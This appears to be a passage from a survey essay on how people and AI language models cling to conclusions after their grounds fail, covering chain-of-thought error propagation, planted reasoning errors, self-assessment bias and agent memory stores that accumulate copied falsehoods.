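The effect extends beyond beliefs about ability. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave people two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some participants also explained in writing why this might be so. The experimenters then revealed that they had invented the case studies, but participants tended to keep their beliefs about firefighters. The results suggested that thinking of explanations helped preserve those beliefs.

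These people may be irrational, or they may have lost track of their reasons. They almost certainly remembered the false evidence, since the experimenters had just discussed it with them, but they may not have known which of their other thoughts it had prompted. A student who hears that she did well might remember times when she judged people correctly. Those memories may be accurate, and they still support her belief after the debriefing, much as Lemma 10 still supports Lemma 13. But she looked for successes only because of the false result. If she had heard that she did badly, she might have remembered her mistakes instead.

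Even a truth maintenance system might keep her belief, because it would list the memories as a separate reason. To correct for the false result, she would also need to know that it had influenced which memories she looked for. This explanation fits the finding about written explanations and the success of the process debriefing, which warned participants about such influences. The results can be explained without plain stubbornness, though the experiments don't rule it out.

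People are much better at giving up a belief when the retraction concerns that belief directly. In *Debriefing works*, researchers showed people fabricated news stories and then gave them a detailed debriefing. A week later, belief in the stories had fallen, and participants found them less believable than new fabricated stories. Some still seemed to remember the events, but most of them no longer believed those memories. A participant who learns that a story is false knows which belief to drop, whereas Ross's students also had to find whatever they had inferred from the false results.

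### Dependency records for an AI agent's memories

Language models that work as agents often save notes and use them in later sessions, and the notes can go out of date. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, adapt truth maintenance to this problem. Their system links each note to the notes that depend on it and gives every note one of four states. When the agent needs information about the present, the state raises or lowers the note's score in the search:

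| State | Meaning | Change to score |
|---|---|---|
| Active | the agent can use the note as it stands | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | something the note depends on has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | the note is mainly useful for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | newer evidence has replaced the note | −0.22 |

A language model judges which notes new evidence replaces, and PACMI marks those notes as superseded. PACMI then follows their links, marking the notes they support as needing verification and any decision that used an affected note as historical only. Suppose an agent has recommended Hotel X because it had rooms on January 10, and then learns that the hotel is sold out. The note about rooms is superseded, the claim that the hotel is suitable needs verification, and the decision to book it is historical only. A note about the hotel that doesn't depend on the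 rooms stays active. PACMI deletes nothing, so the agent can still explain why it chose the hotel.

Unlike Doyle's system, PACMI follows every link from a changed note without checking whether the linked note has other support. If several links reach the same note, it applies the state furthest from active. In the mathematician's notebook, it would mark Lemma 13 as needing verification even though the proof from Lemma 10 is untouched. This caution would only cause an unnecessary check here, but such checks could add up in a large set of notes.

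Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six notes and one piece of new evidence. Each case had three questions: one about the present, one about the past, and one based on the false assumption that the old information was still true. PACMI made 3 errors in 300 answers, while the best of five other methods made 29. The whole difference came from the false-assumption questions, where PACMI was right 97 percent of the time and the next-best method 71 percent. Another method, which rewrote old notes to match the new evidence, answered only 42 percent of the questions about the past correctly, because the rewriting had destroyed the information needed to answer them. The same language model wrote and graded all the answers, which could have biased the scores.

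Following the links contributed less than these totals suggest. When Wang and colleagues turned that part off, errors rose from 3 to 11, which is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). They think the effect was small because the agent could retrieve five entries at a time from a small collection, so it nearly always saw the new evidence anyway. Removing a separate step, which checks whether a question assumes something outdated, raised errors on those 100 questions much more, from 3 to 50. That step requires up to one extra language model call per question.

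The largest limitation is that people supplied the links, so the test shows what an agent can do with a correct dependency record, but not whether it can make one from ordinary notes. The other methods didn't have these links, and every case used the same simple chain, in which the first note supports the second and the third uses the second. Wang and colleagues say the most important missing experiment would compare correct links with links inferred by a language model and deliberately corrupted links. If an agent misses a link, the outdated conclusion stays active, as it did in the cache that ignored the exchange rate.

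## How language models use their own earlier reasoning

PACMI can give each of an agent's notes a state because the notes are separate items in a store. A language model usually has no such store while it is reasoning. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on everything in its input, and each step it writes joins that input. Its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer, is therefore a growing list of earlier conclusions. If it writes "x = 7" after a careful calculation and "y = 4" after a slip, then adds them together, nothing in the input marks the first as checked and the second as unchecked.

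This is close to how Burge thinks people reuse the steps of a long proof, without adding a premise that they checked them. But entitlement, on his account, requires a reliable competence, so it matters how often a model's steps are right and how a mistake affects later steps.

### A running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a very simple task. The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. On each turn it receives one word, adds that word's number to a running total, and replies with the new total. Suppose it slips on the second turn:

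| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's total | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | right |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 67 | wrong |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | 3 | right |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −29 | right |

Sinha and colleagues score each update by itself, so the slip on turn 2 doesn't count against turns 3 and 4, even though their totals are wrong. This score would stay level if the chance of a slip were the same on every turn, but it fell as the task went on. They tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models in several sizes, and all but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

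Accuracy could have fallen because the input was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones in the same format and controlled what share of them were wrong. When all the earlier replies were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, so longer input does reduce accuracy. As they raised the share of wrong replies, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. They call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its input contains its own earlier errors.

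Larger models coped better with length but not with errors. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their earlier totals were correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a column of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. A person who noticed that half her recent totals were wrong would have a reason to slow down and check, whereas these models became more likely to make another error.

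A model can also pass on an old error without making a new one. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process a series of records and number each reply. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the number in one reply, at about step 100, to be ten too high. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number, even though its input contained all the earlier records it needed for a recount. Its count was still ten too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. When a program put the correct count before each new message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

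Errors anywhere in a long answer, not just in the most recent line, can make what the model writes next less accurate. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes experiments that varied how much of an answer was correct so far separately from its length. Correctness and length both affected the accuracy of what the model wrote next, and errors across the whole answer mattered roughly twice as much as errors in the last ten items.

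Self-conditioning is harder to measure in realistic work, where people may disagree about whether a step is a mistake. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed attempts by AI agents on three benchmarks and judged that 20, 33 and 48 percent of the failures resembled self-conditioning. In one such failure, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

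### Working the answer out again

Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with "thinking" versions of Qwen3, trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer. The history kept their answers but not this reasoning. This time, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many of the totals in the history were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, and removing old reasoning may let it approach each turn afresh. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier totals. The models were presumably rederiving each total by adding up all the words from the start. This protects them from earlier mistakes, but over 100 turns it takes 5,050 look-ups instead of 100. It also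 works only because the dictionary and all the words are still in the input.

Writing out reasoning doesn't by itself stop earlier errors from lowering a model's accuracy. The Gemma 3 models can reason step by step when told to, but they stop if their earlier turns contain no reasoning. Sinha and colleagues therefore filled the history with program-generated reasoning that contained planted errors. Gemma 3's accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. These histories contained bad reasoning as well as wrong totals, so the comparison with Qwen3 doesn't show whether the difference comes from Qwen3's training or from the lack of reasoning in its history.

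They also tried telling models to check the previous total on every turn. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks filled its context window and its accuracy collapsed. The thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks themselves. Hiding all but the last few turns worked better, because the model saw fewer of its own mistakes. But this suits a running sum, which needs only the last total, better than a long proof, which may use a lemma many pages after proving it.

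Other researchers have found that models can benefit from seeing less of their own work. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), models in conversation rely too heavily on their past replies and often answer about as well with much less history. *LEAD* (2026) reports that on long tasks, isolating each step helps more than shortening the input, although its method keeps some nearby steps so that the model can correct errors. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports an experiment that changed one earlier reply at a time and replayed the user's messages. The effect depended on which reply was changed, so deleting the oldest text may miss the reply that does the harm.

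The running-sum scores come from 2025 models. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add up in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) shows that models can carry exact values through long chains. In that study, a model computed MD5, a standard hash, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones, so a single wrong digit would have spoiled the result. Sampling each basic operation several times and taking the most common answer made the calculation reliable, because it removed occasional slips before later steps could use them. Taking the most common answer barely helped Gemma 3 with the running sum, perhaps because its samples often shared the same mistakes.

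### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Reasoning models are less resistant when the earlier text is a complete attempt at the problem they are solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The incorrect solutions came from strong open-weight models, so a model was often reading another model's mistakes. Those open-weight models solved the chosen problems only some of the time.

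Most of the open-weight models lost 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52 percent to 19 on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American contest. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 fell from 88 to 82 percent and Gemini 3 Pro from 94 to 90 on the same problems, though each lost nothing on at least one other set. That AIME set had only 13 problems, so the smaller drops could be due to chance.

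Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't solve the problem. In the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, their new solutions were still more like the wrong draft than solutions they wrote without seeing it were. Some models recovered when their own check had rejected the draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy. Ross's students similarly kept part of their opinion of themselves after learning that their scores were false.

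Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it rejected a draft. On problems from the 2024 AIME, its accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 18 to 41 percent, compared with 52 percent without a draft. The gains on three other problem sets were much smaller. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts.

### Text planted in the model's own reasoning

Two groups of researchers planted text directly in models' chains of thought and came to nearly opposite conclusions. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, started from correct reasoning by nine open-weight models on 600 mathematics problems that every one of them had solved. They cut each chain at one of five points, from a tenth to nine tenths of the way through, and made one of seven changes:

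- adding a correct step by another model
- paraphrasing all the reasoning so far
- inserting random characters
- inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia
- adding a wrong step
- adding a made-up mathematical fact
- inserting the opening of some reasoning about an unrelated topic

The same model then continued from that point eight times. Von Recum and colleagues counted it as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models were nearly always robust, and results were similar on science and logic problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst, and early changes did more damage than late ones. The two strongest models stayed over 99 percent accurate even after five wrong steps in a row.

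Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help models recover. They appeared in about 15 percent of sentences in undisturbed reasoning, became more common after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing kept the content of the reasoning but cut the share of these expressions to about 7 percent, and it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. Recovery also made the reasoning longer. In QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, a wrong step added 16 percent to its length and a Wikipedia paragraph added 167 percent.

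Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of its larger model, R1. When asked, the larger of the five could nearly always tell that a passage of reasoning was about a different question. They were much worse at spotting reasoning that addressed the right question but contained errors.

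Yang and colleagues then placed the same passages at the start of the models' own reasoning. Accuracy fell with every kind of passage, by up to 92 percent of its original level. Larger models did no better, and with short irrelevant passages the smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest. In 28 of 30 failures that the researchers examined, the 70-billion-parameter model had continued with the irrelevant topic. Adding "But wait, let me think again" helped most after wrong reasoning and after full solutions to a slightly different question, where it raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points, but at best to only about half the models' normal level.

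The groups tested several of the same models, so the conflict probably comes from the designs:

| | von Recum and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the planted text | the model's own, and correct | none |
| Length of the planted text | usually one step | often a long passage, sometimes a complete solution |
| Problems | only those that every model had solved | standard test sets, including problems the models often fail |

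One of von Recum's results supports this explanation. The test most like Yang's inserts an unrelated opening a tenth of the way through a problem. On logic problems, adding "Wait" after the insertion raised the share of robust cases by about 20 points, so without it the models must have failed in at least about a fifth of cases. After a bad step, a model can go back to correct work it has already done, but it has much less to go back to if its reasoning begins with the bad material.

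### Planted slips and real mistakes

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in models' reasoning and found that the models could still answer correctly without visibly correcting the error. In one example, the error led a model to conclude its reasoning with $20, but it then gave the correct answer, $18. Three DeepSeek models recovered this way on 55 to 78 percent of a set of school mathematics questions and corrected the error openly on fewer than 6 percent. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error openly on 43 percent of these questions and on 82 percent of a harder set.

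In these cases, the models answer correctly even though their reasoning alone would lead a reader to expect a wrong answer. Phan and colleagues considered whether the models had memorised the answers, or had ignored the reasoning and solved the problem again. Neither explanation seems to account for all of the effect, because it persisted with newly written questions and when the researchers hid the question from the model.

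The models rarely recovered in this way from their own mistakes. Without planted errors, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning on 17.5 percent of the school questions. Despite the wrong reasoning, it gave the right answer on 1.9 percent of all the school questions, or about one in nine of those with wrong reasoning. No other combination of model and question set had a higher rate. These figures leave out mistakes that a model corrected before it finished reasoning.

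The difference makes sense because a planted error is usually one that the model wouldn't have made. The model has to look for its own mistakes with the same abilities that produced them, like a mathematician rereading her own proof. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting it without outside feedback. It also reports a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which would make self-correction harder as models improve. Studies of planted errors therefore probably overstate how well models recover in ordinary use.

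### Warning signs that don't reach the text

A model's internal states, the numbers it computes while processing text, can contain information about its mistakes. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a simple statistical model that takes these numbers as input, to predict whether a chain of thought led to a wrong answer. They trained it on 100 mathematics problems and measured its success by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong chain a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

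On 200 other problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.95 for the small model Qwen2.5-3B and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models. When Yuan and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B how confident it was, its ratings averaged 4.87 out of 5 for correct chains and 4.55 for wrong ones. In a smaller sample, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step, while a program that read only the words of that step reached 0.59. Someone who reads or saves the model's conclusion sees its confident wording but not the signal, detected by the probe, that the chain may be wrong.

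Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to get better answers:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Shift the internal states away from the error pattern | accuracy changed by −6 to +4 points |
| Choose the attempt with the lowest error score from 12 | 62 percent correct, against 75 percent for a majority vote |
| Ask the model to try again | accuracy fell by 3 points, or rose by 1 when only wrong answers got a retry |
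| Copy internal states from a correct chain into a wrong one | accuracy usually fell, in one case to zero |

The second and last rows give results for Qwen2.5-3B. Yuan and colleagues also tried a variant of the last method in which they subtracted the error pattern. This raised a larger model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent, but only on a small set of problems.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal can indicate errors but not correct them, and compare it to a thermometer, which can't cure a fever. Part of the explanation may be that the probe scores well by detecting which problems are hard, which wouldn't help it choose between two attempts at the same problem. When they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problems, the gap in the probe's scores for Qwen2.5-3B was equivalent to an AUROC of only about 0.65. This test covered just 18 problems, but its result fits the probe's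 failure to beat a majority vote.

Phan and colleagues had more success with a similar method. They found a pattern in the models' internal states that accompanied silent recovery, and they strengthened that pattern. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school questions with planted errors rose from 77 percent to nearly 90 percent. But on the 2024 AIME without planted errors, none of the four models solved more than one extra problem out of 30.

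### Judging one's own output

Models can also judge a piece of work less accurately because it appears as their own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches, or proposed code changes, for real software problems and rate how likely each was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.

GPT-5 was best at telling its working patches from its failing ones when they appeared in a new conversation as supplied by the user, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. At 0.89, the model would rate a failing patch above a working one in about 11 of 100 random pairs, compared with about one at 0.99. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for failing patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches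 in the same formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone doesn't explain the drop.

More reasoning didn't consistently reduce this bias, although Khullar and colleagues tested that only on ratings of how harmful code was. Reasoning probably helped with the running sum because the models could ignore their earlier totals and work out the new one from the dictionary. A model rating its own patch can't ignore the patch, and if it misread the software problem when it wrote the patch, longer reasoning may only repeat the misreading. Moving the patch to a new conversation restores the better ratings without extra reasoning, and running the software's tests doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

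## How AI agents use conclusions saved from earlier sessions

A mistake in a model's reasoning usually does no further harm once the session ends, because the next session starts with a new input. It can last much longer if the model works as an agent with a memory, a store that it writes to in one session and reads in later ones. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes four basic operations on such a store: writing a new entry, reading the entries relevant to a query, updating an entry and deleting one.

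### What an agent saves

What the agent writes determines how much of its reasoning it can look at later.

| Saved content | How it returns | Whether the reasons survive |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of a task | the agent retrieves records of similar tasks | yes, as far as the agent wrote them out, mistakes included |
| Summary | the agent reads it when it resumes the work | only those that the summary mentions |
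| General rule, such as "heat the food before you put it on the table" | the agent adds it to its input for tasks that it seems to fit | usually not |
| Answer to a question | a program returns it when someone asks a similar question | no |

Many systems find relevant entries by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then retrieve the entries whose embeddings are closest to that of the new task or question. This finds entries on the right subject but doesn't check whether they are true.

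Some programs return a stored answer whenever the new question's embedding is close enough to an old one's, whereas an ordinary cache requires an exact match. This adds the risk of returning the answer to a different question. "Does Lemma 12 hold for all finite groups?" and "Does Lemma 12 hold for all infinite groups?" differ by one word but could have opposite answers. If the program returns the stored answer without running the model, the model can't detect the mismatch. A stricter cut-off prevents some of these mistakes but also saves less work.

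### A store that an agent fills with its own answers

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied what happens when an agent answers questions from a store of records and saves each answer there. They invented facts that no model could already know, such as a financial figure of 68.91 million for a company called Baldrix Holdings. In the main experiment, the store began with one record giving the right figure and nine giving the same wrong figure, which differed by one digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent saw eight records drawn at random, answered a plain question about the fact, and added its answer to the store. Nothing was deleted, so the original true record remained and at most 159 of the final 160 records could be false.

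Chen and colleagues describe each model by its copy function, the probability that it gives a false answer when a certain share of the records it sees are false. They measured this from the runs themselves. The table gives the results for three of their five models:

| False records among the eight | Gemma 3 27B | Granite 4.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3% | 27% | 54% |
| 5 | 4% | 40% | 68% |
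| 6 | 10% | 59% | 88% |
| 7 | 93% | 86% | 90% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models treated the records somewhat like independent evidence, but most of the records were copies. If an agent writes a wrong figure once and then repeats it six times, the seven matching records provide little more evidence than one would. The mathematician must avoid the same double counting when she reads a note and also seems to remember the lemma.

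A false answer makes the next sample more likely to be mostly false, and a true answer makes it less likely. Because the models copy more as the false share rises, each false answer also makes later false answers more likely. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with at least 51 percent of the records false, 39 with at most 31 percent false, and 8 in between. The average false share was 95 percent in the high group and 16 percent in the low group.

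A comparison with an agent that ignores the store shows that copying causes this split. If such an agent gave the false answer 30 percent of the time, it would add about 45 false records to the original nine, and about 34 percent of the store would end up false. When Chen and colleagues simulated this agent, 113 of 300 runs ended between 35 and 50 percent false. Almost no runs with the real models ended in that range.

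Two of Gemma's runs, about different invented facts, diverged early. In both, seven of the first eight records Gemma received were false. In one run it still answered correctly, went on to give the right answer 148 times out of 150, and left 7 percent of the stored records false. In the other it copied the false figure, never gave the right answer, and left 99 percent of the stored records false.

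The outcome also depends heavily on which fact is stored. In a version where the agent received 45 true answers at the start, all five models ended with mostly false stores on four of nine facts and mostly true stores on the other five. A copy function measured on only three facts therefore predicted that Gemma would end with a mostly false store about 9 percent of the time, when the actual figure was 68 percent. When Chen and colleagues measured the function on 22 facts and used it to predict results for 22 others, the predictions were off by an average of 7 or 8 percentage points.

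Stronger models also often ended up with memory stores in which most of the saved conclusions were false. This happened in all 20 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and in 14 of 20 runs of the older GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues had predicted that it would happen in fewer than half of the runs.

### The threshold and the test on real facts

When few of the records in a store are false and an agent samples k of them at a time, the false share grows if the agent copies the only false record in a sample more than 1/k of the time, and shrinks if it copies less often. Suppose 1 percent of a large store is false and the agent samples eight records. The sample contains a false record about 8 percent of the time. If the agent copies a lone false record one time in eight, about 1 percent of its new answers are false, so the false share stays the same.

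Chen and colleagues tested this on the capitals of 36 places from Wikidata, a public database, using another real capital as the false answer. In runs that began with 10 percent of the records false, they predicted whether the false share would rise or fall by comparing each model's copying rate for a lone false record with one eighth. They were right in 353 of 360 runs. Always predicting a fall would have been nearly as accurate, because only about 5 percent of these runs ended with mostly false stores. The researchers also took the copying rates from the same runs whose direction they were predicting.

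The threshold also predicts little about a store that is already mostly false. Based on their copy functions, four of the five models should on average have drifted towards the truth from a store that was 90 percent false, but most of their runs moved further from the truth.

Knowing more about a place made the models less likely to copy a wrong answer, but did not prevent it. When all eight records gave the same wrong capital, models copied it 71 percent of the time for the places they knew least about and 41 percent of the time for those they knew best. With the invented facts, the rate was 100 percent.

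### Four attempts to keep the store accurate

Chen and colleagues gave the agent's store 15 guaranteed true answers during the 150 steps, as if someone had checked the fact 15 times and saved the result. They varied only the timing of these checks. With three runs for each of five models, the store ended mostly false in 20 percent of runs when the checks came first, 33 percent when they were evenly spread and 40 percent when they came last.

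Without any checks, the figure was 47 percent in the same small sample but 79 percent in the 220 later runs, so these percentages are rough. The order of the schedules is more reliable. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with 45 checks and 220 runs for each schedule, and measured how close the store came to the largest false share it could have reached. On average, it reached 59 percent of that maximum with early checks, 67 percent with spread-out checks and 77 percent with late ones.

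Early checks help more partly because the store is small. Adding one true record to a store where 9 of 10 records are false lowers the false share from 90 to 82 percent, while adding one to a store where 144 of 160 are false lowers it only to 89.4 percent. An early check also changes what the agent reads, and therefore what it writes, at every later step, so the harm from an unchecked error in a store like this one includes all the copies the agent will make of it.

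The second intervention saved an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records the agent had just seen. This filter helped all five models when 10 percent of the stored records were false at the start, and hurt all five when 90 percent were. On seven new facts, the final share of false records averaged 73, 75 and 93 percent for three models without the filter, and 99.4 percent for all three with it. The filter made the result worse by rejecting correct answers that would have repaired the store. Agreement with a reasoner's other beliefs is poor evidence of truth when those beliefs were copied from one another.

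Chen and colleagues also replaced one of the eight records with a line giving the agent's own previous answer. When most of the records in the store were true at the start, this helped or made no difference for four of the five models. When most were false at the start, one model did worse and the other four showed no clear change.

Finally, they labelled each record with its source. When most of the stored records were false at the start, the labels reduced the number of mostly false outcomes for only two of the five models. Labels helped when they tracked which records were true, but "written by the agent" doesn't show this, because an agent's answers are only as accurate as the records it reads. In all five models, randomly assigned labels gave results closer to those of misleading labels than to those of accurate ones.

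In a separate test, Gemma could still recover some correct answers from stores that were 90 percent false. It answered correctly 19 percent of the time when asked once. When asked eight times with fresh samples, it gave the right answer at least once for 63 percent of the questions. A user would need another way to check the eight answers to know which one to believe.

### What changed with another retrieval method

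All these results come from an agent that saw a random sample of records, while most real agents retrieve the records that best match the question. When Chen and colleagues switched to ranking records by embeddings, the share of runs that ended with mostly false records fell from 53 percent to 3 percent if 10 percent of the records were false at the start, and rose from 93 percent to 100 percent if 90 percent were. Only two models had enough completed runs to count, with ten runs each at each starting level.

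The ranking couldn't favour the true records, because the question doesn't contain the answer. It returned the same eight records step after step, so the agent rarely got a lucky or unlucky sample, and the store moved towards the extreme it had started closer to. Chen and colleagues then mixed random and ranked records in different proportions to test whether this lack of variation explained the change. A single run kept the results from meeting the standard they had set in advance. The percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to a deployed agent without testing that agent's retrieval method.

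### Keeping records or keeping rules

The store in that experiment held only answers. Many agents instead save general rules that they infer from experience, and an agent can relearn a bad rule after someone deletes it. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that it should search every cupboard before going to the microwave. It follows the rule and saves a record of what it did. Someone deletes the rule, but the agent later reads the record and infers the same rule again. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

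Their method, Anti-Persistence, keeps full records of what the agent did and whether it succeeded, but no rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves up to five records of similar tasks and uses them in one of four ways:

- reading the records directly
- extracting patterns of action from successes
- drawing up a plan from successes
- writing warnings from failures, with a success for contrast if it has one

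It chooses among these options based on how well each has worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra call to the model and a bonus for options it has tried less. After the task, it saves the new record and discards the guidance. The agent works out new guidance for each task from saved records, so it doesn't have to repeat the original experience.

Wang and colleagues tested this with three models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and school science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted new ones. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed in four of the nine combinations, and the average over all nine:

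| | Records only | Rules only | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, household | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout, science | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, science | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| Average of all nine | 53.5 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 59.9 |

Anti-Persistence beat these three designs and four other published methods in seven of the nine combinations. Both exceptions involved Gemma. Keeping both records and rules did better on science tasks, and Reflexion, which has agents write reflections on their failures, scored 98.0 percent on household tasks against 97.3 for Anti-Persistence. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between runs.

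Rebuilding the guidance didn't make the agent slower overall, partly because the agent sometimes read the records directly and sometimes finished in fewer steps. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 model calls per task, compared with about 9.5 for records alone.

The clearest evidence against saving rules comes from a comparison in which the agent generated guidance in the same way but either discarded it or kept it for later tasks. Llama completed 54.7 percent of the household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7 percent when it kept it. Qwen completed 96.0 and 92.7 percent, respectively. Discarding the guidance also led to better results in both shopping comparisons.

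This shows that the saved guidance did harm, but not that it did so by reproducing errors. Wang and colleagues did find that in most of six settings, rules inferred from tasks where the agent had used a suspect rule were more often suspect themselves. But they counted a rule as suspect if tasks that used it had a lower success rate, which may only mean that the agent used the rule on harder tasks. Anti-Persistence can also reproduce errors, since temporary guidance affects what the agent does and therefore what it records.

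### How rewriting damages good notes

Saved rules can be wrong even when the experience behind them is sound. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, started with 19 visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI type that GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The model went through the same puzzles again with the correct solutions, rewriting its notes on how to solve them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it failed on 46 percent of the puzzles when it used its notes. When it wrote its notes from the whole set at once, it still solved every puzzle.

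Nineteen puzzles is a small sample, so Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test with 33 puzzles and ten attempts at each. The success rate per attempt fell from 58.5 percent without notes to 38.5 percent with notes that had been through ten rounds of rewriting. The model had solved every puzzle at least once without notes, but with them it failed all ten attempts on 13 of the 33.

To find out which part of the process did the damage, they changed what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its memory:

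| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing notes | 43.2% |
| Added notes while seeing the old ones | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted notes, but never rewrote any | 64.0% |
| Added notes without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the full records | 76.6% |

Rewriting notes did harm, and so did reading old notes while writing new ones, presumably because mistakes in the old notes affected the new ones. Even the best way of writing notes lost something compared with the full records. The models often dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, as people can when they remember a lemma. They also combined lessons from different kinds of problem. When they had seen only one kind, they wrote notes that fitted those examples but failed on simple variations.

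More capable models had the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested four of them as coding agents that could inspect, revise and delete entries in their own memory. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 with it, and then fell to 68. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 percent without memory to 58, then fell to 48, which was still better than without memory.

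Agents sometimes do better with rules than with records. On AppWorld, which tests agents in simulated phone and computer apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74 percent of tasks with one kind of distilled notes and at most 70 percent with records. Records also keep growing, so an agent eventually can't read them all. Gilbert Harman's worry about clutter therefore applies to agents too, but these results suggest keeping the records as evidence even when the agent also writes rules from them, so that it can return to the original record when a rule fails.

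### Notes that have gone out of date

A conclusion that was right when an agent saved it can also be wrong by the time the agent reads it. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested how four small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) handle such outdated notes. When an outdated note was the model's only information, all four followed it at least 92 percent of the time. This is hardly a fault, since nothing in the input showed that the note was outdated.

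The more revealing tests also gave the model the current answer. For example, an authoritative calendar entry said that a meeting was in Room B, while an old note said Room A. Without the note, the models answered correctly at least 98 percent of the time. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look more credible in three stages, for example by making it appear more recent. The table shows how often each model followed it:

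| Outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stage 1 | 48% | 43% | 9% | 2% |
| Stage 2 | 43% | 45% | 83% | 94% |
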